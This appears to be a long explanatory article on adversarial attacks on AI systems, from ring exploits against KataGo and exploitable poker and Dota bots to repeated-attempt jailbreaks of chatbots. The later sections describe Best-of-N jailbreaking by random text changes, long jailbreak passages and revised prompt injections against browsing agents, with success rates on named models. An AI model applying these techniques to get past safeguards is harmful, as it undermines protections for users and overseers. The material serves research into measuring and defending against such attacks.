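The program that went through nine rounds also held up better than its loss to the ninth adversary suggests. That adversary had been trained against every earlier version of the program in turn. An outside attacker would normally see only the final version, so Tseng and colleagues took the same early adversary and trained it against that version alone. It progressed quickly at first, winning more than 60 per cent of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo.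 Reaching a similar level at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much compute. After 1,401 GPU-days, it won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, and it had stopped improving.

This attack also used a ring, but this one was held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a narrow gap between them. An opponent normally cannot cut it because the owner can answer on the other side. At the end, the adversary threatened to cut one joint. The program connected it, as it would in an ordinary game, and lost the whole ring on the next move. It could have captured one of several exposed enemy stones instead. The losing move came immediately before the capture, which may be why a longer search was enough to avoid it.

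The researchers then guessed that they would get a more powerful attack by starting from the finished original adversary, which already won at high search against the undefended KataGo. The guess was wrong. The new adversary, which spent its first few moves passing, won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096 before it too stopped improving. The table compares these attacks with the passing exploit and the ring attacks that kept working:

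| Attack | Victim | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ring | KataGo, 2022 | 97% (4,096 visits) | 72% (10 million visits) |
| Bigger ring | KataGo, May 2024 | 75% (4,096 visits) | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| Ninth adversary's ring | Program after nine rounds | 59% (4,096 visits) | 42% (65,536 visits) |
| December ring | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% (4,096 visits) | 27% (65,536 visits) |
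| Ring after early passes | Program after nine rounds | 91% (512 visits) | 5% (4,096 visits) |
| Ring with bamboo joints | Program after nine rounds | 81% (512 visits) | 4% (4,096 visits) |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 91% (512 visits) | Sharp fall (above 1,024 visits) |
| Passing, simulating KataGo's search | KataGo, 2022 | 88% (8 visits) | 8% (16 visits) |

The defended programs needed much less search to benefit from it than the undefended KataGo had. Two adversaries attacked the finished nine-round program without access to its earlier versions. They almost always lost at 4,096 visits, although their complete training histories took about 1,400 and 2,400 GPU-days. The ninth adversary shows that the program still had a serious weakness at that level of search, but these two did not find it.

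More search makes a program stronger, and all the exploits became less effective as search increased. Tseng and colleagues therefore compared the results with how quickly a program pulls ahead of a copy of itself limited to 512 visits as its own search increases. By this standard, the victims overcame the gift and bamboo-joint attacks fairly efficiently, but they needed more search to beat the strongest ring attacks than to beat their limited copies.

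### Could anyone have told which attacks would last?

An exploit's win rate at 512 visits was a poor predictor of whether it would survive. The gift and both outside ring attacks won between 81 and 91 per cent of games at that level, but their win rates later collapsed. The kind of trap was not a reliable predictor either, since the two outside attacks collapsed despite using rings.

Tseng and colleagues examined how the adversaries had trained to find out why some attacks survived more search. None of the new attacks on KataGo and its defended versions trained against more than 1,024 victim visits, but some still worked at 65,536. Those that did had generally used more compute, and several had started from an adversary that already won at high search. But the bigger-ring attack and the attack that began by passing had both started that way and followed similar training schedules, and only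 the first kept working. The researchers concluded that small differences early in training can determine which exploit an adversary learns.

The researchers also tried starting an adversary from KataGo itself, which plays Go far better than any of their other starting points. This adversary made no progress over 50 million training steps, by which point others had clearly begun to improve. Starting from a stronger player did not produce a better attacker in this case, though the researchers could not rule out a later breakthrough.

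A stalled attack is hard to interpret because it may later improve suddenly, as the original adversary did after struggling against search. Tseng and colleagues say that the bamboo-joint attack could have been permanently stuck at 1,401 GPU-days or close to a similar jump, and its training curve fits either possibility. The best available clue to whether an exploit will survive more search is how the error works. More search is likely to remove an error that a program can discover by looking two or three moves ahead, while an error whose consequences an attacker can delay is more likely to last. This explanation fits the gift and the original ring attack, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and it has not yet been shown to predict new ones.

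### Why finding attacks cost 18 times as much as resisting them

Over the nine rounds, training the defended program took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The gap was widest in the fourth round, with 8 GPU-days for the defence and 1,195 for the attack. The researchers think they wasted 420 of those 1,195 on a poor training schedule, but without them the overall ratio would still be about 17.

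The defender had the easier task. It trained against a fixed opponent that kept using the same trap, so nearly every game exposed the mistake it had to correct. In the first round, its results stopped improving after only 14 GPU-days. The adversary began each round with a strategy that had just stopped working and had to find a variation that the defender could not yet handle. It also had to play many more games, and each game took more compute as the defender's search increased.

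The defender was not necessarily winning. A developer who uses this method needs resources for both attack and defense, because the program can learn only from attacks that somebody has already found. The resources needed to find them limited how many rounds the researchers could run and how good the attacks were. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, they stopped training the adversary while it was still doing poorly against defenders using 16 or more visits, so the next version of the program practised against a weak opponent.

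Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, especially if researchers find a more efficient way to generate them. They also suggest looking for training methods that help a program generalise from fewer examples. Whether more attacks would be enough depends on how many versions of the trap there are, and KataGo's developer argues in the *Beyond the Board* discussion that the number is enormous. A ring can be large or small, with or without an eye, and the result can depend on how many liberties each nearby group has, whether the group inside is alive, and much else. Once an adversary finds one version that wins, its training does little to push it towards others. Each round of retraining may therefore remove only one or two weaknesses.

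### What the vulnerable programs have in common

The transformer result rules out convolution as the common cause of the ring weakness. A participant in the *Beyond the Board* discussion had speculated that convolutional networks were inherently vulnerable, but conceded that this now looked wrong. Convolution may still make the problem worse in KataGo. The researchers trained a small convolutional network in the same way as the transformer, and it became vulnerable to the original attack at a lower playing strength. They think this suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust.

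The transformer's adversary still beat it regularly on a 13-by-13 board, which suggests that the weakness was not simply a result of having too few layers to evaluate a large ring. If its 16 layers were the problem, it should have done much better on small boards, where rings are smaller. The researchers also built a ring position on an 11-by-11 board that was winning for Black. At 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 per cent, but this fell to 1.7 per cent when they swapped one stone to break the ring. At 2,048 visits it evaluated the original position correctly, so more search could repair this particular error. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or another design, would avoid the weakness.

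That leaves self-play, or deep learning more generally, as the most likely explanation. A program that plays only against itself may have little reason to explore unusual positions such as rings. KataGo's developer thinks that what networks learn about ordinary fights between groups does not carry over well enough to rings. The experiments cannot separate the effect of self-play from that of deep learning because all the defended programs learned mainly through self-play. Too few examples cannot be the whole explanation, because the program in the nine rounds played thousands of games against ring attacks and still failed against the next variation, whereas people usually understand the idea after seeing it a few times.

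### KataGo's record in 2025 and 2026

The most recent published win rates for ring attacks on KataGo are apparently those for the May 2024 network. In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that, thanks to extra training examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He also called the underlying research problem unsolved, because some unusual combination of a large ring and other features will still make the network fail. His description is consistent with the experiments, but it covers individual positions and gives no win rate for a newly trained adversary.

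In 2026, KataGo lost a well-publicised three-game match to Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, who started with a two-stone handicap and won two games. Lantz discusses the match in *Go Lives*. Shin played normal Go rather than using a ring attack, and in one game he followed a long opening sequence he had memorised.

In the summer of 2026, KataGo's developers released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, promises stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights in *Transformers are here*, but gives no results for rings. Tseng and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to assume that the new design removes the weakness. But their transformer was much weaker than KataGo's and had no special training on ring positions, so the experiment cannot show how the new networks would do against an adversary trained to beat them.

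## Why does self-play leave such holes, and is Go alone?

In every training game KataGo played against itself, its opponent was trying to win. Wang and colleagues note that one might hope such training would make a program robust, because self-play should already have turned up any exploit that is easy to find. Game theory supports this hope for an idealised form of self-play, but the training that developers can run in practice falls well short of that ideal.

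### Best responses and exploitability

A best response to a fixed strategy is the strategy that does best against it on average. A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent gains by playing a best response to it than they would if both sides played perfectly. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

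In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move a third of the time. Suppose a player chooses rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. A win scores one point and a loss scores minus one. The best response is to play paper every time, which wins 40 per cent of games and loses 30 per cent, for an average gain of 0.1 points a game. Even the strongest opponent can't do better than that, so the flaw stays small.

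Go has about 10^172 possible states, far too many for anyone to compute a best response to a program. Training an opponent to beat the program still gives a lower bound on its exploitability, because a best response would do at least as well as that opponent. A successful attack therefore proves that the program is exploitable, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it isn't.

### Idealised and practical self-play

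A rock-paper-scissors player who always switches to the best response to their own last strategy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never improves. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, solves this by responding to the average of all earlier play. After one rock, the best response is paper, and it stays paper until paper has become common enough to make scissors better. Over time the share of each move approaches a third, a mix that no opponent can exploit.

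This result depends on finding an exact best response at every step and on averaging over the whole history. A program like KataGo does neither. Its training adjusts the network a little at a time to do better in positions from recent games. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that such training may settle into a local equilibrium, in which neither side gains from a small change but a very different opponent would win. They therefore expect an adversary that starts from random behaviour to have a good chance of finding the weakness. This may help explain why the adversary that Tseng and colleagues started from KataGo itself made no progress.

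According to *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022), self-play trains a program on one particular range of positions, and an opponent can use legal moves to take the game outside that range.

### How an attacker steers

Rock-paper-scissors ends after a single choice, so an opponent can't create a situation that suits them, but in Go both players influence which positions arise. Suppose a program plays perfectly except in one kind of winning position, from which it always loses. If that position comes up once in every million games of self-play, the program loses at most one game in a million because of the flaw. In the 57 million games KataGo had played in training, the position would come up about 57 times. Even then, the program's opponent, a copy of itself, would misjudge the position too and might not exploit the mistake.

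Now suppose an opponent can bring about the position in 97 per cent of games. The program loses all of those games, although nothing about it has changed. Write P(s) for the share of games that reach a position s, and L(s) for the chance that the program's mistake there costs it the game. If at most one such mistake decides each game, then:

Cost in self-play = Σ P_self(s) · L(s)

Cost under attack = maximum over all opponents of Σ P_opponent(s) · L(s)

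The first line is an average over the positions that self-play visits, and the second is a maximum over those an attacker can reach. Training reduces the average. A mistake in a position that self-play almost never visits adds almost nothing to that average, however bad it is, so training does little to correct it.

The attacker may have to play badly to reach the position, but in Go this can do surprisingly little harm. Only winning counts, so a player who is already losing gives up nothing by falling further behind. The ring adversary can sacrifice most of the board because one capture makes up for the loss.

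A frozen victim is also easier to steer because it cannot adapt. Gleave's and Timbers's teams both treat the victim as part of the environment and use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to find ways to beat it.

An adversary cannot always steer the game into a position the victim misplays. The victim's ordinary moves may lead away from it, or reaching it may depend on luck. If a card player blunders only with one very rare hand, an adversary who cannot influence the deal has to wait for that hand like any other opponent.

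### Do the best players form a ranking?

In a transitive game, a player who beats a second player also beats everyone the second player beats, so there are no loops like the one between KataGo, its adversary and human players. Self-play works well in such a game because a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that the games people enjoy become more transitive as skill increases. They picture a game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of loops in which styles beat one another. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at the upper tip, where skill decides nearly everything.

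They proved that the middle is very wide by showing that Go contains a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, players use their early stones to encode an identity number, then win or lose on purpose according to a table. They relied on experiments for the narrow tip. For most games they collected about 1,000 players, chiefly ordinary search programs with different depths and random seeds, and sorted them into clusters. The first cluster holds the players that an equilibrium mixture of the whole sample would use, the second holds those that an equilibrium mixture of the remaining players would use, and so on. Large clusters indicate many loops. The clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the top, including in 3-by-3 Go. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape for xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

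Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence against this account, since their loop includes a program far stronger than any human. In a sample of only KataGo and a human professional, the first cluster is KataGo alone. Adding the adversary puts all three in the first cluster, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the professional, and the professional beats the adversary.

The spinning top could still be the right shape. No opponent can outscore a perfect player over games with both colours, so loops must disappear at the tip. The Go results show that a program can beat every human and still be well below the tip. They also suggest that the sampling missed strategies that specialise in beating a particular opponent. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, and a sample of 1,000 search programs is unlikely to include such a specialist.

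Czarnecki and colleagues warned that training can produce highly exploitable strategies, and suggested that loops may be a bigger problem for algorithms than for people. They also expected programs to need less varied opponents as they grew stronger, which has held up less well. After nine rounds of training against ring attacks, a superhuman Go program still lost most of its games to the next attack.

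### Robots that fall over

Gleave's team tried the attack on simulated robots before anyone used it on KataGo. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker and reach a line. The runner had trained by self-play, and a normal blocker from the same training stopped it in 47 per cent of games. The adversarial blocker trained for less than 3 per cent as many steps as the runner, which took around eight hours on four processor cores. It stopped the runner in 86 per cent of games without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell too, without being touched.

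Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner to find out why the adversary won. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of its games against the adversary but lost 78 per cent against the normal blocker, much more than before. So the adversary's wins had depended on what the runner saw of it. Strange behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of games.

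The attack was less successful in other games. In humanoid sumo, a player who falls loses immediately, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack also did poorly against four-legged robots, whose bodies have fewer joints for an adversary to arrange in confusing ways. The researchers take this as evidence that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what the victim observes, though they compared only two body types.

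### A second Go program, and poker

Timbers and colleagues independently trained exploiters against a DeepMind copy of AlphaZero, the self-play program whose method KataGo builds on. They first attacked it at 800 simulations per move, roughly equivalent to 800 visits, then started at one simulation and increased the number in stages. They report that the win rate improved to around 90 per cent. Wang's team reads the paper's curves as showing 90 per cent against the program without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits. They estimate that at 800 visits the program played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

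The experiment also compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how they learned to evaluate positions. The stronger version won about 77 per cent of their head-to-head games, but an exploiter won roughly 40 per cent of games against it and only 20 per cent against the weaker version. A developer who picked the winner of head-to-head games might therefore pick the version that is easier to attack. However, the 20 and 40 per cent are lower bounds, and the later jump to around 90 per cent shows that such bounds can be far below the true figures.

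Leading poker programs of the mid-2010s reached their strategies differently. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em was too large to solve directly, so they solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested four of these programs with a simple exploiter that had access to each program's strategy. The exploiter used the program's bets to calculate the probability of each hand the program might hold. It looked only one action ahead, choosing its best action on the assumption that nobody would bet again.

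The table gives the exploiter's winnings in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

| What the exploiter could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Use 56 bet sizes in all four rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Use two bet sizes, in the last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
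| Use 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Each of the four poker programs could lose more than four times as much to its worst opponent as it would by folding every hand. Yet less than 0.024 big blinds per hand had separated the top three programs in the 2016 competition, which included Slumbot and Act1. Slumbot beat Act1 there but proved more exploitable, and AlphaZero was likewise stronger but more exploitable.

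The second row shows how a badly designed attack can hide a serious weakness. When the exploiter could bet from the start, it committed its money before learning much about the program's cards, and against three of the programs it won only a fraction of what was available. Most of the weakness came from grouping similar hands together, which let an opponent who could tell the hands apart profit whenever the program could not.

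### The internet against OpenAI Five

OpenAI ran the largest public test of this kind in April 2019. OpenAI Five controlled a team of five characters in the video game Dota 2 and had just beaten the world champions. It played 80 per cent of its training games against the current version of itself and the rest against older versions. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could exploit its earlier one-on-one program, and said before the event that it didn't know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. Irpan (2019) predicted that with so many people trying, somebody would find a strategy unusual enough to work.

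*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams over four days. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0 per cent.

The 42 losses were spread very unevenly. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that only 29 teams won any games, and that one of them won ten. ONE Esports attributes those ten consecutive wins to consistent split-pushing, a strategy in which players attack in separate parts of the map at once. A team with a 1 per cent chance in each game would essentially never win ten in a row, so this team had found a repeatable way to win.

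Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, drew a more reassuring conclusion in GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. He said players had worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses, but nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. That is fair up to a point, since split-pushing is a normal Dota tactic that takes skill, and it did not spread to thousands of teams over the weekend. The results fit both Irpan's prediction and Brockman's summary, because some strong players could exploit the program's weakness and most players could not. Players had four days and no automated search, so the event provides little evidence of what a trained adversary would have achieved.

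### Methods that aim for an equilibrium

The clearest example of a game-playing system without a serious hole is Cepheus, which plays limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 10^14 decision points, few enough for researchers to calculate exploitability exactly. They could therefore check whether each change improved a program's worst case as well as its results against other programs. By 2015 this work had produced Cepheus, which essentially solved the game after more than 900 processor-years of computation.

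An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it does not take full advantage of weak opponents. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a program to adapt to its opponent's earlier hands in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game. It won about one big blind per hand from flawed opponents, twice as much as a similar program without this ability. A player who departs from equilibrium to win more can become exploitable, although the paper reports that the program lost nothing against equilibrium opponents.

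In larger games, researchers try to approach an equilibrium but cannot check how close they are. Two groups have reached top-level play in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, using self-play with regularisation, a penalty that restrains how the strategy changes during training and so helps prevent endless cycling. Wins against strong players show that these methods work well in practice, but the programs may still have holes, because Stratego is much too large for researchers to calculate exploitability exactly.

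Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) went back to a simpler approach. Their agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, always playing against its current version. It then came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings on the public ladder, won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

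These results show that no strategy well known to the game's regular players reliably beats the agent. The 256 games against one expert are a modest test of whether the agent can be exploited, because someone who plays that many games has time to look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. Even a perfect player would lose some games when so much of the map is hidden, so the 67 losses do not by themselves indicate a flaw.

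The ladder results don't show how the agent would fare against an opponent trained to exploit it. They are compatible both with an agent close to equilibrium and with one that loses nearly every game to the right opponent. KataGo also had an excellent record against people who were trying to play well, and its adversary needed about a million games to learn the ring trap, nearly a thousand times as many as the agent played on the ladder. Straka and colleagues have released their training code and a simulator that runs more than 40 million game turns a second on one graphics processor, so anyone can now train such an opponent with little compute.

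## Why does success rise when an attacker simply tries again?

The adversaries that beat KataGo needed long training to learn which positions to steer towards. An attacker facing a chatbot sometimes needs no such skill, because a model that refuses a request once may answer it if asked again.

### One target

Suppose each attempt on a single target succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and k in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker needs only one success, so:

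Chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, 63 per cent in 1,000 and more than 99 per cent in 5,000. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 for every 1,000 further attempts.

When p is small, the chance that none of k attempts succeeds, (1 − p)^k, is close to e^(−kp), so the attacker's chance of success depends almost entirely on the product kp. If a developer makes failures ten times rarer, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success, which is little protection if attempts take almost no money or effort.

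### Many targets

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repetition across many targets. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and sent each one to a model up to 10,000 times, making small random changes to the text each time, such as changing the capitalization. A second model judged the replies, and they stopped attacking with a request after its first success. People then checked every reply the judge had flagged.

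In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6 per cent of requests when asked once in plain words. The paper's attack succeeded on 41 per cent of requests within 100 attempts and 78 per cent within 10,000. For GPT-4o, the figures were 50 and 89 per cent. Similar methods worked on images and speech. A defence called circuit breaking reduced the success rate on a small Llama model from 94 per cent of requests to 52 per cent. The later conference version also reports that the method broke o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering.

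These success rates are high, but they rise far more slowly than the formula for one target would predict. If all 159 requests had the same p, success on 41 per cent of them after 100 attempts would imply a p of about 0.5 per cent, and the attack would have succeeded on 99.5 per cent of them after 1,000 attempts. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it still failed on 22 per cent of them after 10,000 attempts.

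Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted most of the models well:

−log(attack success rate after k attempts) = a · k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants for each model, and the success rate is a share of requests, not of attempts. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the left-hand side by the same number, whereas for a single target each tenfold increase divides it by a larger number than the last.

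Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by looking at each request separately. They used data from the Best-of-N attack, which several of them had also worked on. The attacker's failure rate on each request did fall exponentially, as the formula predicts. But p varied enormously between requests, and for some it was so low that thousands of attempts could fail.

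A hypothetical example shows how this slows the rise in the average success rate. Half the requests have a p of 0.1, a quarter have 0.01, an eighth have 0.001, and so on, with each group half as large as the last and ten times harder to break.

| Attempts on each request | Success where p = 0.1 | Success where p = 0.01 | Success where p = 0.001 | Share of all requests still unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
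| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 65% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 33% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 16% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 8% |

Each group goes from mostly unbroken to almost entirely broken within two rows, but a harder group always remains. After 100 attempts at each request, 67 per cent of the requests are broken. A tester who put the set's average p, about 5 per cent, into the formula for one target would expect more than 99 per cent.

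### Where the power law comes from

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law when the targets thin out in a particular way as p approaches zero. Write f(p) for how densely the targets are packed around each value of p. If, for some b greater than zero,

f(p) ≈ C · p^(b − 1) for very small p

then, for large k,

−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

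C and Γ(b), the gamma function evaluated at b, are constants. Conversely, under mild technical conditions, a power law in the number of attempts implies this pattern among the hardest targets.

Roughly speaking, k attempts break most targets whose chance of breaking on a single attempt, p, is well above 1/k, and few whose p is well below it. The share of targets with p below 1/k is proportional to (1/k)^b, so the unbroken share shrinks at the same rate. Once most targets are broken, −log(success rate) almost equals the unbroken share. At 90 per cent success, −log(success rate) is 0.105 and the unbroken share is 0.1.

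With an exponent of 0.3, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves the remaining failures (10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.5). An attacker who has failed on 20 per cent of targets after 1,000 attempts on each would still fail on about 10 per cent after 10,000 attempts and 5 per cent after 100,000. Getting from 20 per cent to 2 per cent would take more than 2,000 times as many attempts. By contrast, for a single target with a chance of success per attempt (p) of 0.001, going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts cuts the chance of failure from 37 per cent to less than 1 in 20,000.

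The exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the Best-of-N text attacks ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini.

The theorem does not explain why real targets are spread out this way. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people who build benchmarks deliberately include tasks of varied difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a tidy pattern. Part of the difficulty seems to lie in the requests themselves. Hughes and colleagues found that requests needing many attempts on one model usually needed many on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

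The exponent therefore describes a combination of model, requests and attack method, and a different set of requests could give a different exponent. It is also of little use for predicting whether an attacker will get an answer to one particular request, because that depends on the p of that request.

Success against Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, rose faster than a power law would predict. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so no extremely hard requests slowed the average. If the hardest request in a set has a 0.01 chance of success per attempt, the share still unbroken after k attempts is at most 0.99^k on average. Hughes and colleagues reported 94 per cent success against the same model after human checking, so the automated judge had probably counted the attack as successful on a few requests where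 it had failed.

The theorem also lets researchers estimate the curve with less computation. They can estimate how p varies across requests and calculate the average from that, instead of fitting a line to the success rate at many values of k. Requests for which every sampled attempt failed still count, as cases where p is too small for the sample to detect. On artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues matched the accuracy of the usual method with roughly 100 to 10,000 times less computation. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later used a related method to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts.

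### Text that makes every attempt more likely to work

An attacker who can raise the chance that each attempt succeeds needs fewer attempts. Hughes and colleagues put the same long jailbreak passage before every request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On its own, the passage worked on 6.3 per cent of requests. Combining it with random changes produced a 74 per cent success rate in 274 attempts, while random changes alone needed about 6,000 attempts to reach the same rate.

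*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that adding text to a request can also change how success rises with repeated attempts. The study sampled many replies to harmful requests, with and without extra text that software had tuned to weaken refusals. The paper calls this text a prompt injection, although it works as a jailbreak. The share of requests for which no attempt had succeeded fell as a power of the number of samples without the extra text, but could fall exponentially with it. The paper calls this a change from polynomial to exponential growth in success, but it is the failures that decline exponentially, since success cannot exceed 100 per cent.

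The mathematics needs only a few assumptions. For a given request and context, each reply is safe with some probability P, independently of the other replies, and P varies from case to case. The remaining assumption concerns the safest cases. P has an upper limit, written e^(−μ), where μ is zero or more, and the share of cases within a small fraction ε of that limit is proportional to ε^ν. Halder and colleagues then show that, for large k,

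Share of cases with no unsafe reply ≈ constant · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

If μ is zero, some cases are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe. The last factor is then always 1, and the result is Schaeffer and colleagues' power law with ν in place of b. If μ is greater than zero, even the safest case has some fixed chance of producing an unsafe reply, and the last factor eventually dominates. For example, if the safest case gives a safe reply 99 per cent of the time, the last factor is about 0.37 after 100 samples and 0.00004 after 1,000. Llama 3 8B's behaviour under the Best-of-N attack looks like this second situation, although no one had added any tuned text.

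Halder and colleagues also propose a physical model of why added text might have this effect. They treat a language model as a spin glass, a kind of magnet whose atoms pull on one another in conflicting directions, so it can settle into many different states. Each reply corresponds to one state, and they label some clusters of states unsafe. Added text acts like a magnetic field that pulls towards the unsafe clusters. A short text gives a weak field and leaves the power law in place, while a long one gives a strong field and an exponential decline. The physical model is far simpler than any real chatbot, with a vocabulary of only two symbols. The formula above does not depend on this model, so it could be right even if the comparison with magnets is wrong.

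Promptfoo's *Prompt Length Exponential Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on language models, lists the ten models in the experiments:

- From Meta, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B.
- From the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 2 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B.
- From OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.
- From Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports broadly consistent behaviour across models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, two methods of producing the added text, and two sets of harmful requests. But the exponential decline did not appear everywhere. Under attack, Llama 3.2 3B clearly departed from a power law, while GPT-4.5 stayed close to one. Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to how strong the attack was relative to each model's safety training.

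### A dispute over both curves

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, doubts that either curve is a law. In an experiment with 10,000 randomly altered copies of each request, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, instead of staying fixed. Biroli's explanation is that extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires.

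Biroli argues that the exponential decline in the attack's failure rate may result from the size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request. Once an attack has broken nearly all the others, the average failure rate depends on that one request, and the chance that every attempt on a single request fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. In Biroli's data, with 400 requests, the shift to exponential decline came after about 100 attempts on one small model, and it came sooner with smaller samples of the requests.

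This must eventually happen with any finite test, provided every request has some chance of being broken. It does not refute Halder and colleagues, who compared curves with and without added text, because Biroli did not test such text. But it does mean that a bend in the curve is weak evidence that even the safest possible request would fail at some fixed rate, because a few hundred requests may not include the ones that would take the most attempts to break.

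Biroli's model also implies that a short test can rank two victims in the wrong order. If requests vary widely in difficulty, the attacker succeeds on the easy ones early, which makes the victim look weak, but needs a great many attempts to succeed on the hardest. A victim with the same typical difficulty but less variation looks stronger after a few attempts and weaker after many.

### What the attacker needs besides patience

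The formula for one target assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker gains little from repetition if every attempt fails for the same reason. Hughes and colleagues saw minimal improvement from sending the same plain text up to 500 times at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model nearly always choose its most likely next word. Randomly changing the text avoided much of this problem. With those changes, a temperature of zero lowered the final success rate by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

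Attempts are also not independent when the attacker learns from earlier failures, and they can succeed much more often than the formula predicts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested prompt injections against AI agents that browse the web. Against GPT-5.5, the original injections succeeded on 0.49 per cent of 1,024 tasks. Sixty-four independent attempts at that rate would succeed on about 27 per cent of tasks, or fewer if some tasks were harder than others. An attacker who revised the injections, with up to 64 attempts per task, succeeded on 65 per cent. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the original injections succeeded more often than against GPT-5.5, on 2.05 per cent of tasks, but the revised ones succeeded less often, on 31 per cent.

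Repetition is attractive to an attacker only when attempts are cheap. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 to run their attack on GPT-4o with a limit of 100 attempts. However, a provider can make repetition harder by limiting requests.

The attacker must then recognise which attempt worked. If each reply has a probability p of being good, someone who collects 1,000 replies but picks one at random, unable to tell good from bad, still has only a probability p of picking a good one. An imperfect check helps, but can still accept mostly bad replies. If p is 0.001 and the check accepts every good reply along with one in every 100 bad ones, only about 9 per cent of the replies it accepts will be good.

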